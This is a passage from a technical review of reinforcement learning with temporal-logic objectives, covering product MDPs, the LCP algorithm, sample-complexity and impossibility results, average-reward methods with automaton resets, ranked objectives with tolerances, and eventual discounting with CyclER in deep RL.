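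Suppose the designer drops the formula and minimises long-run average cost, with a cost of R per step once the packet has arrived and S per step once it is stolen. The monitored route costs R on average, and the risky route costs pS + (1 − p)R. The risky route is cheaper only if R is greater than S, so the designer has to penalise receipt more than theft to get the intended behaviour. With p = 0.5, R = 1 and S = 10, the monitored route costs 1 and the risky route costs 5.5, so the agent takes the monitored route and hands its packet to the eavesdropper.

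This happens because the single step at which the hacker reads the packet has no effect on a long-run average. A discounted cost with a large penalty for that step would solve the problem, as would separate states for "received unread" and "received after being read". A product MDP adds this kind of memory automatically. The example is therefore a good argument against long-run average costs on the original states, but a weaker one against cost design in general.

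### From samples to a policy

The algorithm, called LTL Constrained Planning (LCP), works on the product MDP:

1. Sample every action in every state often enough to learn which transitions are possible, and estimate their probabilities.
2. Use the possible transitions to find the accepting end components.
3. Find a cheap policy inside each component that keeps visiting an accepting state.
4. Find the best way to reach the components from the starting state.
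5. Join the pieces: follow the policy from step 4 until the agent enters a component, then switch to that component's own policy.

In steps 3 and 4 the algorithm plans optimistically. It uses whichever transition probabilities consistent with the samples make the cost lowest. More samples narrow the range of consistent probabilities and bring the optimistic cost closer to the true one.

Step 3 is delicate because the cheapest behaviour inside a component may never visit the accepting state. In an example from the paper, the agent can go back and forth between two ordinary states at a cost of 4 per step, or make a three-step loop through an accepting state, with costs of 7, 7 and 4. Taking only the short loop costs 4 per step but violates the formula. A uniform policy, which picks either loop with equal probability, satisfies the formula at a cost that the paper puts at 5, the mean of the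 two loops' average costs of 4 and 6. (The agent spends more time in the longer loop, so the average per step is really 5.2.)

A better policy takes the long loop only rarely. If it does so with probability η, its average cost per step is

$$\frac{8+10\eta}{2+\eta}$$

This is 4.03 for η = 0.01, and the policy still satisfies the formula with probability 1. LCP therefore takes the lowest-cost policy in each component and mixes in a small share of random actions. The cost approaches 4 as η shrinks but does not reach it for any positive η, which is the postponement problem again. For this reason, LCP only aims to get within a chosen tolerance of the limiting cost.

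The resulting behaviour can be almost useless. In the task of walking between an office and a coffee room for ever, every step cost 1, so the average cost was 1 whatever the robot did. Under the learned policy, the robot mostly stood still and occasionally moved at random. This satisfied the formula with probability 1, but the time for one round trip could grow exponentially. Voloshin and colleagues then wrote a stricter formula that required the robot to reach the office in one step and make every later crossing in five. Under the new policy, the robot completed a round trip every 10 steps.

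### How the algorithm puts the formula first

Step 4 is a stochastic shortest-path problem, in which an agent with uncertain movements looks for the cheapest way to a destination. Each component i is a destination with a final charge of λgᵢ, where gᵢ is the long-run cost of the policy found for it. For every state outside the components, the algorithm repeatedly updates an estimate v(s) of the remaining cost:

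$$v(s)=\min\left\{\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\min_{\tilde P}\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s,a,s')\,v(s')\Big],\;\frac{\bar V}{\varepsilon_\varphi}\right\}$$

Here c(s, a) is the cost of a step, P̃ ranges over the plausible transition probabilities, and ε_φ is the tolerated loss of satisfaction probability. V̄ exceeds the cost J + λg of every policy. Without the cap V̄/ε_φ, the cost of getting stuck outside every component would be infinite.

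The cap turns the ranking into a weighted sum of failure probability and cost. The weight on failure probability is V̄/ε_φ, so a policy that is worse by ε_φ incurs an extra penalty of V̄, which is more than it could save in other costs. When the gap is smaller than ε_φ, lower costs can outweigh it. With ε_φ = 0.01, a route that satisfies the formula with probability 0.9999 instead of 1 incurs an extra penalty of 1% of V̄. The algorithm prefers that route if it saves more than this in other costs, whereas an exact ranking would reject it regardless of the saving.

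Treating every component as a destination can also prevent the agent from reaching a better one. If the only way to region B is through region A, the agent stops at A even when λ is above 15 and B is better. Voloshin and colleagues describe a variant that solves the shortest-path problem for every non-empty subset of the components and keeps the best solution. Ten components would require solving 1,023 such problems, though the bound on the number of samples stays polynomial.

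### How many samples the guarantee needs

The main theorem assumes that all costs are positive and that the designer knows a number β > 0 that is no larger than any non-zero transition probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, LCP then returns a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε_φ of the best and whose cost is at most ε_V above the optimum. For each state and action it needs

$$n=\tilde O\left(\frac1\beta+\frac{1}{\varepsilon_V^2}\left[\frac{|S|^2\bar V^4}{c_{\min}^2\varepsilon_\varphi^4}+\lambda^2\sum_i\frac{|A_i|^2c_{\max}^2}{(1-\bar\Delta_i)^2}\right]\right)$$

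samples, where Õ hides constants and logarithms. The three terms correspond to finding the components, reaching them and planning inside them. |S| is the number of product states, |Aᵢ| is the number in component i, and c_min and c_max are the smallest and largest step costs. The number Δ̄ᵢ is close to 1 when the agent's position in component i depends for a long time on where it entered.

Halving ε_φ multiplies the second term by 16, while halving ε_V multiplies it by 4. These worst-case numbers are very large. One experiment used a simplified version of the game Pacman with about 6,000 state-action pairs and five actions, so roughly 1,200 states. With the paper's settings of V̄ = 100 and a cost tolerance of 3, the second term exceeds 10¹³ even for ε_φ = 1, but LCP found a good policy after 11 samples per pair.

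### Experiments

The baseline was Logically Constrained Reinforcement Learning (LCRL), an earlier method based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. LCRL rewards the agent only for satisfying the formula. A second version, "shaped" LCRL, also guided the agent by lowering costs, for example whenever the automaton advanced.

| Task | Formula | LCP | LCRL | Shaped LCRL |
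|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman on a 5 × 8 grid | eventually eat the food, always avoid the ghost | approached probability 1 fastest | learned poorly | better than LCRL, slower than LCP |
| Mountain Car, divided into 32 × 32 cells | eventually reach the flag | approached probability 1 | failed | did relatively well |
| Packet delivery with p = 0.5 | always safe | found the best policy | nearly optimal | worse than LCRL |
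| Office and coffee room with time limits | reach each room on schedule | followed the schedule | learned poorly | slightly better |

Each task used 20 random seeds, except packet delivery, which used 40. In Pacman, the ghost chased the agent with probability 0.4 and otherwise moved at random. A run counted as a success if the agent ate the food and survived 100 steps.

The comparison favours LCP in one respect, because LCP can query the simulator about any state while LCRL has to learn from whole runs. The experiments are good evidence that LCP learns to satisfy formulas from few samples, but they provide almost no evidence about how well it minimises cost. Every step cost 1 in every task, so all policies had the same long-run cost, and the only way to reduce cost was to arrive sooner. The experiments therefore reveal little about the trade-off between transient and long-run cost.

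### Why finite data may not be enough

Without the assumption about β, learning is impossible for most formulas. In the earlier example, a robot can slip on a wet ramp and fall into a basement with no way out. Even if the chance of slipping were 1 in 100,000 per use, the robot would have a 99% chance of using the ramp 1,000 times without slipping. But a robot that uses this ramp for ever will eventually slip, so its probability of satisfying "always keep working" is 0, whereas it would be 1 if the ramp never caused a slip.

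Discounted reward has no such jump. If the robot earns 1 per step and γ = 0.9, its return is 10 with no risk and about 9.999 when every step carries a risk of 1 in 100,000. A small error in an estimated probability causes only a small error in the return, but it can change a satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove this as a theorem about probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. For any ε and δ the user chooses, a PAC algorithm returns a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

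Their basic example has a state g with two actions. One leads to a goal h with probability p, the other leads to a dead end q with probability p, and both otherwise leave the agent in g. The formula is F h. Always choosing the right action satisfies it with probability 1, and always choosing the wrong one never does. Until the agent has seen a transition out of g, it can only guess which action is which. Any algorithm that works whichever way round the actions are therefore needs at least

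$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is 161 samples when p = 0.01, 1,609 when p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as we like, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every environment with three states and two actions.

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which we can always tell whether a run satisfies it. "Stay on the dock for the next 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always" and "eventually" without a time limit do not. For any formula that does not meet it, there is a pattern of labels that can repeat any number of times and still leave a later event able to change whether the run satisfies the formula. They build an environment that repeats this pattern and leaves it with probability p, which reproduces the problem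 at g. The proof also covers agents with a simulator, so the simulator in LCP does not avoid the problem by itself.

The difficulty remains even when the policy is fixed. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) ask whether samples can establish that a given policy reaches a target with probability 1. As proof, they look for a function that gives each state a non-negative score, with the expected score falling by at least a fixed amount at every step until the agent reaches the target. They show that no number of samples based only on the environment's size is enough to find such a function or to check a proposed one.

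### What a known lower bound buys

If every possible transition has probability at least β, an agent that takes n samples will miss a given transition with probability at most (1 − β)ⁿ. With β = 0.01, the chance of missing a possible slip in 688 samples is below 0.1%, so an agent that has seen no slip by then can treat slipping as impossible. Once the agent knows which transitions exist, it also knows the accepting end components exactly, because these don't depend on how likely each transition is. Small errors in the estimated probabilities then have a limited effect.

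Akshay and colleagues call the assumption mild and standard, whereas Voloshin and colleagues concede that their assumptions are strong, though weaker than those of comparable methods. β is easy to find in a board game or a simulator whose random events the designer wrote. Choosing β for a physical robot requires a claim about the rarest event that can happen, which is usually what the designer knows least about.

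Setting β too high produces false confidence. If the designer sets β = 0.01 and the true chance of slipping is 1 in 100,000, the agent has a more than 99% chance of seeing no slip in 688 samples. If it sees none, it will include the ramp in an accepting end component, wrongly indicating that the robot can use it for ever. A more cautious β of one in a million requires 6.9 million samples per state-action pair for the same level of confidence, or about 41 billion in total for an environment the size of the Pacman task.

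A designer who knows which transitions are possible does not need β. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists this knowledge as an alternative that also permits guarantees. It may be easier to obtain, since an engineer can often tell that a robot might slip on a ramp without knowing how likely a slip is. Another option is to change the task, for example by adding a deadline to the formula or using a discounted version of LTL.

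### Learning without a simulator

Many robots cannot start from an arbitrary state and have to learn from runs that begin in the same place. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) gives a method for this setting called ω-PAC. It treats any action with too few samples as if it led straight to success, which encourages the agent to try that action.

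Instead of β, ω-PAC needs the recurrence time T. This is a number of steps large enough that, under every stationary deterministic policy, a run has with probability at least 1 − ε visited at least twice every state of the set where it will remain for ever. The number of samples is polynomial in T, the size of the MDP, 1/ε and 1/δ.

The guarantee requires many samples even in a small grid world. The product MDP had 12 states and 4 actions, with T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. For these values, the theorem requires about 71 million samples for each state-action pair and guarantees a satisfaction probability within 6ε = 0.3 of the best. The program ran for about 40 minutes, and Perez and colleagues saw no run end with a suboptimal policy. A designer who doesn't know T can bound it using the smallest transition probability, but if that is 0.2, the bound for this grid is about 22 billion steps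 instead of 19.

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure performance during learning instead. If v* is the best satisfaction probability and v_k is that of the policy used in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

$$R(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(v^*-v_k)$$

An algorithm is regret-free if R(K)/K tends to 0. This algorithm has regret of order √K, up to logarithmic factors, so it is regret-free. In each episode it follows the policy that would be best under the most favourable plausible probabilities, and it stops at a deadline so that a stuck agent does not waste time. On a 4 × 4 grid it converged much faster than ω-PAC, probably because it updates its policy after every episode instead of waiting until it has enough samples.

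The method still needs a lower bound p_min on the transition probabilities to learn which transitions exist. The number of samples this stage requires grows with 1/p_min^|S|, because reaching a particular state may take a long series of unlikely moves. Majumdar and colleagues nevertheless call the stage polynomial. With p_min = 0.01 and the 17 states of their 6 × 6 grid, it needs more than 10³⁴ samples. Their experiments skipped it by assuming the possible transitions were already known. LCP needs only about 1/β samples per pair to learn which transitions exist, because it uses a simulator that lets the agent go directly to any state.

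Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, object that a regret-free learner may keep returning to bad policies for ever. For example, a learner that fails completely in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has an average regret of only 0.01 after 10,000 episodes, but it never stops failing. Their algorithm does not need to know p_min. It starts with a guess of ½ for p_min and halves it at each stage, tightening its error tolerances at the same rate. For a ramp with a slip probability of 1 in 100,000, the guess is low enough from stage 17 onwards. With probability 1, the algorithm eventually reaches a stage after which all its policies are optimal.

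This guarantee is consistent with the impossibility theorem because it sets no deadline. The stage at which the policies become optimal depends on the unknown probabilities, so the agent cannot detect when it has reached that stage, although Palasamudram and colleagues can use it in their proof. These three methods also maximise only the satisfaction probability. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) does add constraints to the requirement of visiting certain states infinitely often, and it proves near-optimal bounds on the number of samples, but like LCP it relies on a simulator.

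## Ranking the formula above an average reward in tasks that never end

Kazemi and colleagues designed their method, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in March 2026, for agents that run continuously, such as a robot working in a building. Unlike a simulated robot, such an agent can't be put back at its starting point after every trial. The method ranks a temporal-logic formula above a long-run average reward. It is also model-free, meaning the agent learns the values of its actions directly and never estimates transition probabilities.

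### Why discounting and resets fit poorly

Whether a run satisfies GF office does not depend on its first million steps, but discounting with γ = 0.99 gives the first 500 steps more than 99% of the total weight. A designer can move γ closer to 1, but learning then becomes slower and less stable. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know.

Earlier model-free methods also divide training into episodes and return the agent to its starting state after each one. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gave the first model-free solution for ω-regular conditions, the class that Büchi automata can express and that includes all of LTL. It turns the formula into the task of reaching a target state, much as Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo did with their state g. Resetting a real robot means that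 someone has to carry it back after every episode. An agent that always starts afresh also gets little practice in recovering from its mistakes.

The average reward of a policy suits endless tasks better:

$$\bar R(\pi)=\liminf_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t\right]$$

The lim inf is the ordinary limit if the average converges, and otherwise the lowest level it keeps returning to. A finite stretch at the start of a run affects neither this average nor whether the run satisfies GF office.

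### Absolute liveness and communicating environments

The method accepts only formulas that express absolute liveness. Such a formula φ is satisfiable, and any run that satisfies it still does if we add any finite sequence of steps to the start. Equivalently, φ means the same as Fφ. The formulas F inspected, GF office and FG office are examples.

No finite beginning can violate a formula of this kind, but that property alone is not quite enough, because the beginning can still affect whether the formula holds. One example is "the robot starts on its dock, or it visits the charger at some point". After any beginning, the robot can still visit the charger later. But a run that starts on the dock and never reaches the charger satisfies the formula, and it no longer does if one step in the corridor is added at the front.

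The environment must be communicating, which means that from every state some policy can reach every other state. The corridor with an office at one end and a coffee room at the other meets this condition, but it would not if we added the basement with no way out.

Together, these conditions imply that the highest satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1. If any policy satisfies the formula with positive probability, the product MDP contains an accepting end component. The agent can keep trying to reach that component, because failed attempts don't trap the agent and, being finite, don't affect whether the formula is satisfied. It can therefore satisfy the formula with probability 1. Otherwise, all policies tie at 0 and are ranked by reward alone.

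### Resetting the automaton instead of the robot

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that outputs rewards based on the labels of a run. If it copies the automaton and gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, the product MDP may not be communicating, even if the environment is. For example, the formula (FG office) ∨ (FG ¬office) requires the robot to eventually stay in the office for good or stay out of it for good. The automaton has to choose one of these branches and can never reach the other afterwards, so an agent that learns from a single run without resets would never explore the other branch.

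Kazemi and colleagues add an action that returns the automaton to its initial state while the robot stays where it is. This makes every product state reachable from every other. The reset erases the automaton's record of the past, which is harmless because a finite past cannot affect whether an absolute-liveness formula holds.

Resetting for ever would be harmful, however, so each reset earns a negative reward c. Suppose that every policy that resets for ever does so at least once every 50 steps on average. Such a policy can earn at most 49 between resets, so with c = −50 its average is negative, whereas a policy that stops resetting averages at least 0. In general, c must be less than −1/p, where p is the lowest long-run frequency of resets among the stationary deterministic policies that reset for ever. In an unknown environment the designer does not know p, so they have to find a suitable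 c by experiment.

The agent can then use an existing algorithm called Differential Q-learning. It keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action in each product state and an estimate r̄ of the best average reward. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it computes

$$\delta=r-\bar r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

and adds αδ to Q(s, a) and ηαδ to r̄, where α and η are small positive numbers. Subtracting r̄ replaces discounting: an action scores well if it leads to more reward than the average.

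### Adding a reward below the formula

Several groups had already ranked objectives in model-free learning. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) ranked several formulas without a separate reward. *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2021) put a safety formula first, a general LTL formula second and a discounted reward third. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) ranked any number of ordinary rewards.

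To rank the formula above an average reward, Kazemi and colleagues give the reward machine two layers. In the first, the agent collects the designer's reward. At each step, with a small probability β, it drops into the second layer, where every reward is lowered by a fixed amount, large enough that the best reward there is worse than the worst in the first layer. An accepting transition returns the agent to the first layer. A reset does too, but it carries a heavy penalty. With β = 0.05, the agent collects the designer's reward for about 20 steps at a time and then has to show that it can still make progress on the formula.

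Their theorem covers policies that depend only on the current product state, including the layer. For any ε > 0, if β is small enough and the reset penalty is large enough for that β, every such policy that maximises the machine's average reward also has the highest satisfaction probability, and its average of the designer's reward is within ε of the best possible under the ranking. If β shrinks towards 0 while the policy runs, this loss disappears, but the policy needs unlimited memory.

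The convergence guarantee, like that of Palasamudram and colleagues, doesn't bound how long learning takes. It also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every product state. The thresholds for β and the penalty depend on the unknown environment. The penalty in the proof grows roughly in proportion to 1/β, so greater precision about reward requires a smaller β and a larger penalty.

### What the ranking costs

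Suppose a robot can move freely between two states. It receives a reward of 1 per step in state A and 0 in state B, and the formula GF B requires it to visit B infinitely often. Without the formula, its best average reward would be 1. If it spends one step in every n at B, its average reward is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 for n = 10 and 0.999 for n = 1,000. Ranking the formula above the reward can therefore lower the average by as little as the designer likes. If the robot keeps lengthening the gaps between visits, the average does not fall below 1, which is a harmless-looking form of the postponement problem.

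Visiting B at ever longer intervals is harmless only if the timing of the visits does not matter. If B is a maintenance bay, a robot that does this satisfies the formula but does not get regular maintenance. The designer could instead require that, from some moment on, the robot visits B at least once in every 100 steps. This is still an absolute-liveness formula, and it limits the average reward to 0.99.

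With other formulas, the ranking sharply lowers the average reward even in this tiny environment. Under FG B, the robot must eventually stay in B for good, so its average reward falls from 1 to 0. If the formula only had to be satisfied with probability 0.95, the robot could choose A for good in 5% of runs and average 0.05, but the ranking rules this out.

### Experiments

Kazemi and colleagues first tested learning without resets, using ten tasks with a formula and no second objective. They compared their method with the 2018 method of Hahn and colleagues and the 2020 method of Bozkurt, Wang and two co-authors, which discounts differently in accepting states. They trained each method on each task with 200 random settings of the learning parameters, for 10 million steps per setting. The two older methods failed under every setting on many tasks. The new method reached probability 1 on every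 task under at least one setting, though a user still has to find a setting that works.

When the older methods could use resets and all parameters were tuned by hand, the new method was fastest on three of the ten tasks. On a small frozen-lake task it took 1 second, compared with 20 for the 2018 method and 10 for the 2020 method. On a double grid with 5,183 product states it took 16 seconds, compared with about 3 for each of the others. The main reason to use average reward is therefore to handle tasks where resets are unavailable, and speed is a much weaker reason.

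Seven further tasks added a reward below the formula. The learned policies satisfied the formula with probability 1 in all of them, after at most two seconds of training:

| Task | Environment states | Product states | Average reward | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state example | 2 | 8 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Vessels | 24 | 576 | −0.100 | 0 |
| 4 × 4 grid, two versions | 16 | 256 and 512 | 0.002 and 0.004 | 0 |
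| 5 × 5 grid, two versions | 25 | 400 and 800 | −0.001 in both | 0 |
| 4 × 7 grid | 28 | 896 | 0.000 | 0 |

Two of the grid results are slightly above the best possible value, so the averages must contain some sampling error. The 0.999 is also puzzling given the listed default of β = 0.05. In this version of the two-state example, the steps to and from the unrewarded state both earn nothing, so k rewarded steps between visits give an average of k/(k + 2). The default corresponds to k = 20 and an average of about 0.91, whereas 0.999 requires about 2,000 rewarded steps between visits. The researchers probably used a much smaller β or reduced it after training, as their theory allows. The tasks are also tiny, and there was no competing method for the ranked problem.

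### What the method leaves out

The method does not cover ordinary safety rules. A robot that enters a hazardous area once has violated G ¬hazard, whatever it does afterwards. Kazemi and colleagues note that putting F in front of any satisfiable formula gives an absolute-liveness formula, but FG ¬hazard lets the robot enter hazardous areas any finite number of times, as long as it eventually stops. A long-run average could not enforce G ¬hazard anyway, as the packet-delivery example showed. An agent that starts with no knowledge may also have to enter a hazardous area to discover which actions lead there.

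The charging rule G(low_battery → F charger) is also excluded, because a run violates it if the battery runs low once and the robot never charges again, even if the battery is never low afterwards. A strict deadline, such as a visit to the maintenance bay in every 100 steps from the start, is excluded too.

The environment must be communicating, which excludes any environment where the agent can do irreversible damage. Kazemi and colleagues relax this requirement to allow states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy, but only for formulas whose truth doesn't change when a finite beginning is added to or removed from a run, such as GF office. The relaxed requirement still excludes environments where the agent can choose between two regions that it could never leave.

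### When a mistake is irreversible

When mistakes can be irreversible, ranking the formula above the average reward involves a trade-off between risk and reward. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that patrols four corner rooms, A, B, C and D. A dangling wire blocks the direct path between A and B. The robot can go the long way round through D and C and then retrace its steps, or it can try to repair the wire, with a 1 in 5 chance of permanent damage. A discounted reward for each completed round favours the repair.

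An average reward can also favour the repair. If neighbouring rooms are equally far apart, a round takes six legs by the long way and four after a successful repair. The long way gives 1/6 ≈ 0.167 rounds per leg, and attempting the repair gives an expected 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2. Ranking the formula "patrol for ever" above the average reward selects the long way, because it satisfies the formula with probability 1, compared with 0.8 for the repair.

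That seems sensible at a risk of 1 in 5. But under this ranking the robot would still take the long way if the risk were one in a million, and it would complete a third fewer rounds forever. This dilemma cannot arise in a communicating environment, because no mistake there permanently lowers the best attainable probability of satisfying the formula.

Ranking one formula above another is just as severe. In the grid world of Bozkurt and colleagues, one route always completes the task but obeys the safety rule with probability only 0.8. The other always obeys the rule but gets stuck with probability 0.36, so it completes the task with probability 0.64. Ranking safety first selects the second route. A single formula requiring both safety and the task selects the first, because that route satisfies both with probability 0.8 rather than 0.64.

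### Tolerances

The usual reply is to let the first objective fall slightly short of its maximum. Skalse and colleagues define a ranking with tolerances, which for a formula and a reward means maximising reward among the policies that satisfy

$$\Pr(\pi\models\varphi)\ge\max_{\pi'}\Pr(\pi'\models\varphi)-\varepsilon$$

This threshold is measured from the best attainable probability, so the designer cannot accidentally set an impossible one. With ε = 0.01, the patrol robot would repair the wire if the risk were one in a million, but would no longer repair it every time if the risk were one in five.

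A tolerance moves the abrupt change in priorities but does not remove it. If the repair has a 1 in 5 risk, the robot could still attempt it in 5% of runs, which lowers its satisfaction probability to 0.99. This would raise its average reward by only 1%, from 0.1667 to 0.1683 rounds per leg, but under this ranking the robot would still use the whole tolerance. Once the tolerance is used up, no gain in reward would justify lowering the probability further.

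Learning algorithms need some tolerance when comparing estimates of the first objective. Hahn and colleagues (2021) explain that without it, even a tiny estimation error would outweigh every real difference in the second objective. If two actions are equally likely to satisfy the formula but their estimated probabilities are 0.9501 and 0.9499, an exact ranking picks the first regardless of reward. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore kept every action whose estimated safety value was within a tolerance of the best, and lowered that tolerance from 0.5 to 0.05 during training.

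Applying the tolerance to each action separately is risky because small losses add up. Skalse and colleagues prove that a tolerance of τ per action can reduce the first objective by up to τ/(1 − γ) in the long run. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that bound is 1, the entire range of a probability. The wet ramp, with its 1 in 100 chance of a fall into the basement, is an example. Each use lowers the best attainable probability of working for ever from 1 to 0.99, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows the ramp every time. A robot that keeps using it will eventually fall with probability 1. A tolerance on the whole policy would prevent this, but the agent would then have to track the policy's total risk instead of comparing actions one state at a time.

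## Adding a weighted formula reward in deep reinforcement learning

Most of the learning methods described so far store a table with a value for every product state, which is impossible when states consist of continuously varying positions and speeds. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an action. Training gradually adjusts the network to make actions followed by high returns more likely. Because this training maximises a single number, Shah and colleagues turn the ranked problem into a weighted sum of reward and formula value. They also add Cycle Experience Replay (CyclER). Without it, the agent in their experiments mostly learned nothing about the formula.

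### Counting visits instead of time

The simplest substitute for the satisfaction probability is a reward of 1 for every step in an accepting automaton state, discounted in the usual way. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, show how this reward fails in an example with two actions. Action A always leads to an accepting state that the agent then revisits every second step. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent occupies at every step from then on, and otherwise to a dead end. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, action A has a return of 1/(1 − γ²), about 50, and action B has an expected return of 0.6/(1 − γ) = 60. The agent therefore chooses B and satisfies the formula with probability 0.6, although A would satisfy it with probability 1.

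Their remedy, eventual discounting, ignores the time between visits:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_\varphi^{\,n_t}\,\mathbf{1}[q_t\text{ is accepting}]\right]$$

Here q_t is the automaton state at step t, n_t is the number of accepting visits before step t, and γ_φ is a discount factor used only for the formula. Each visit counts γ_φ times as much as the one before, regardless of how many steps separate them. A run that satisfies the formula makes infinitely many visits and earns 1/(1 − γ_φ). With γ_φ = 0.99, action A now earns 100 and action B earns 60. Dividing by 100 gives their satisfaction probabilities, 1 and 0.6.

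The match is not always exact, because a run can make many visits and then violate the formula. If O(π) is the average number of accepting visits on the runs that violate it, then

$$\Pr(\pi\models\varphi)\;\le\;(1-\gamma_\varphi)V(\pi)\;\le\;\Pr(\pi\models\varphi)+O(\pi)\ln\frac{1}{\gamma_\varphi}$$

The wet ramp, where the robot has a 1 in 100 chance of falling on each round, shows how large the error can be. A robot that always uses the ramp completes 99 rounds on average before it falls, and its satisfaction probability is 0. With γ_φ = 0.99, its scaled value (1 − γ_φ)V is about 0.5. Raising γ_φ to 0.9999 lowers this to 0.01, but a ramp with a smaller risk would need a γ_φ even closer to 1. In a finite product MDP, some value of γ_φ is always high enough, but it depends on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know. With infinitely many policies, there may be no such value.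 Some policies could then look like the best ones "until the heat death of the universe", as Voloshin and colleagues put it, because they fail so late.

### How large the weight must be

Shah and colleagues maximise

$$R(\pi)+\lambda V(\pi)$$

and ask when this gives the same answer as ranking V first and reward second. They assume a gap ε > 0 between the highest attainable value, V_max, and the value of every policy that falls short of it. Let R_max and R_min be the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. Their theorem is that any policy maximising the sum also solves the ranked problem if

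$$\lambda>\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

The proof uses the fact that every return lies between R_min/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ). A policy that gives up some formula value can therefore gain at most (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ) in reward, and it loses at least λε. Once λε is larger than this maximum gain, giving up formula value always lowers the sum, so a policy that maximises the sum must reach V_max and collect the most reward among the policies that do.

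If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.98, λ must exceed 50/ε, which is 50 when the gap ε is 1 and 5,000 when it is 0.01. To know ε, a designer would need the values of the best and next-best policies, which amounts to having already solved the problem.

The gap may also be zero. A finite set of policies always has a positive gap, but a neural network can represent infinitely many policies. An agent that takes a wrong turn once in a million decisions may have a value just below V_max, and one that errs once in a billion comes closer. Shah and colleagues give an example of an infinite set with a positive gap, in which one policy always hits the target and all the others stay near the opposite end of a line. They call such examples "toyish". They also note that the assumption of a positive gap is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier two-route example, there is no gap if the robot may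 mix the routes in any proportion, yet every λ above 60 still selects the long route.

The case where no policy attains V_max is more serious. As λ grows, the weighted sum then favours ever smaller improvements in V, regardless of their effect on the reward.

Eventual discounting also doesn't solve the postponement problem, since it was designed to ignore delay. The parcel robot still has no best policy for any positive λ, so the theorem, which describes the best policies, is vacuous in this case.

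In practice, Shah and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune, for example by raising it until the agent visits accepting states often enough. Other methods adjust the weight automatically during training; *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a Lagrangian method to do this.

### Why agents ignore the formula

A large λ guarantees nothing about what an agent will learn. One of the test environments, FlatWorld, is a plane with a red, a green, a yellow and a blue region, and an agent that moves by at most a tenth of a unit per step along each axis. The formula requires it to visit red, green and yellow again and again and never to enter blue:

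$$G(F\,\text{red}\;\&\;F\,\text{green}\;\&\;F\,\text{yellow})\;\&\;G\,\neg\text{blue}$$

Small purple regions scattered over the plane pay a reward of 1 per visit and have nothing to do with the formula.

An untrained agent moves more or less at random. It soon reaches a purple region, and training makes the moves that led there more likely. The formula gives no reward until a run completes a whole round and visits an accepting state, so until then its term in the sum is zero, whatever the value of λ. Suppose a random run has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching each of the three regions once it has reached the one before. Then one run in 8,000 completes a round, and at 128 runs per update, the batch size in these experiments, the first success takes about 60 updates on average. By then the agent has learned to stay near the purple regions, and the chance of a full round has probably fallen further.

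The baseline in the experiments used λ = 1,000, the weight that had worked best in a search. Its agent made no accepting visits and earned a reward of 103.4. One round per run would have added about 1,000 to its score, so the weight was large enough to make satisfying the formula worthwhile, but the agent never discovered this.

This baseline already included a remedy for sparse rewards, LTL-guided counterfactual experience replay (LCER), which comes from the paper on eventual discounting. LCER relies on the designer knowing all the automaton's rules, even when the environment is unknown. After each run, the algorithm replays the recorded movements with the automaton started in each of its other states. Suppose the office robot walks into the coffee room while its automaton is in "seek office". It receives no reward, but the same steps replayed from "seek coffee" end in "round complete" and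 produce one. The agent can practise the second half of a task before it has mastered the first. Voloshin and colleagues found that LCER clearly sped up learning in all their environments except a driving simulator. Those tests had no second reward to compete with the formula's.

### Crediting progress along accepting paths

CyclER instead gives partial credit within the run the agent actually made. It works in four steps:

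1. Before training, list every path through the automaton that leads from the initial state to an accepting state without unnecessary loops, and every such path from one accepting state to the next.
2. After a run, compare it with each path. If a path has k transitions, each of them that the agent took earns 1/k.
3. Choose the path with the highest total, and use its credits as the rewards for the steps of the run.
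4. Whenever the run reaches an accepting state, start again from there with the second list of paths.

A transition earns credit only once between accepting visits. Otherwise an agent could collect credit forever by repeating a loop that contains part of an accepting path, without completing the path. The network therefore receives a record of the transitions already used, along with the environment state and the automaton state.

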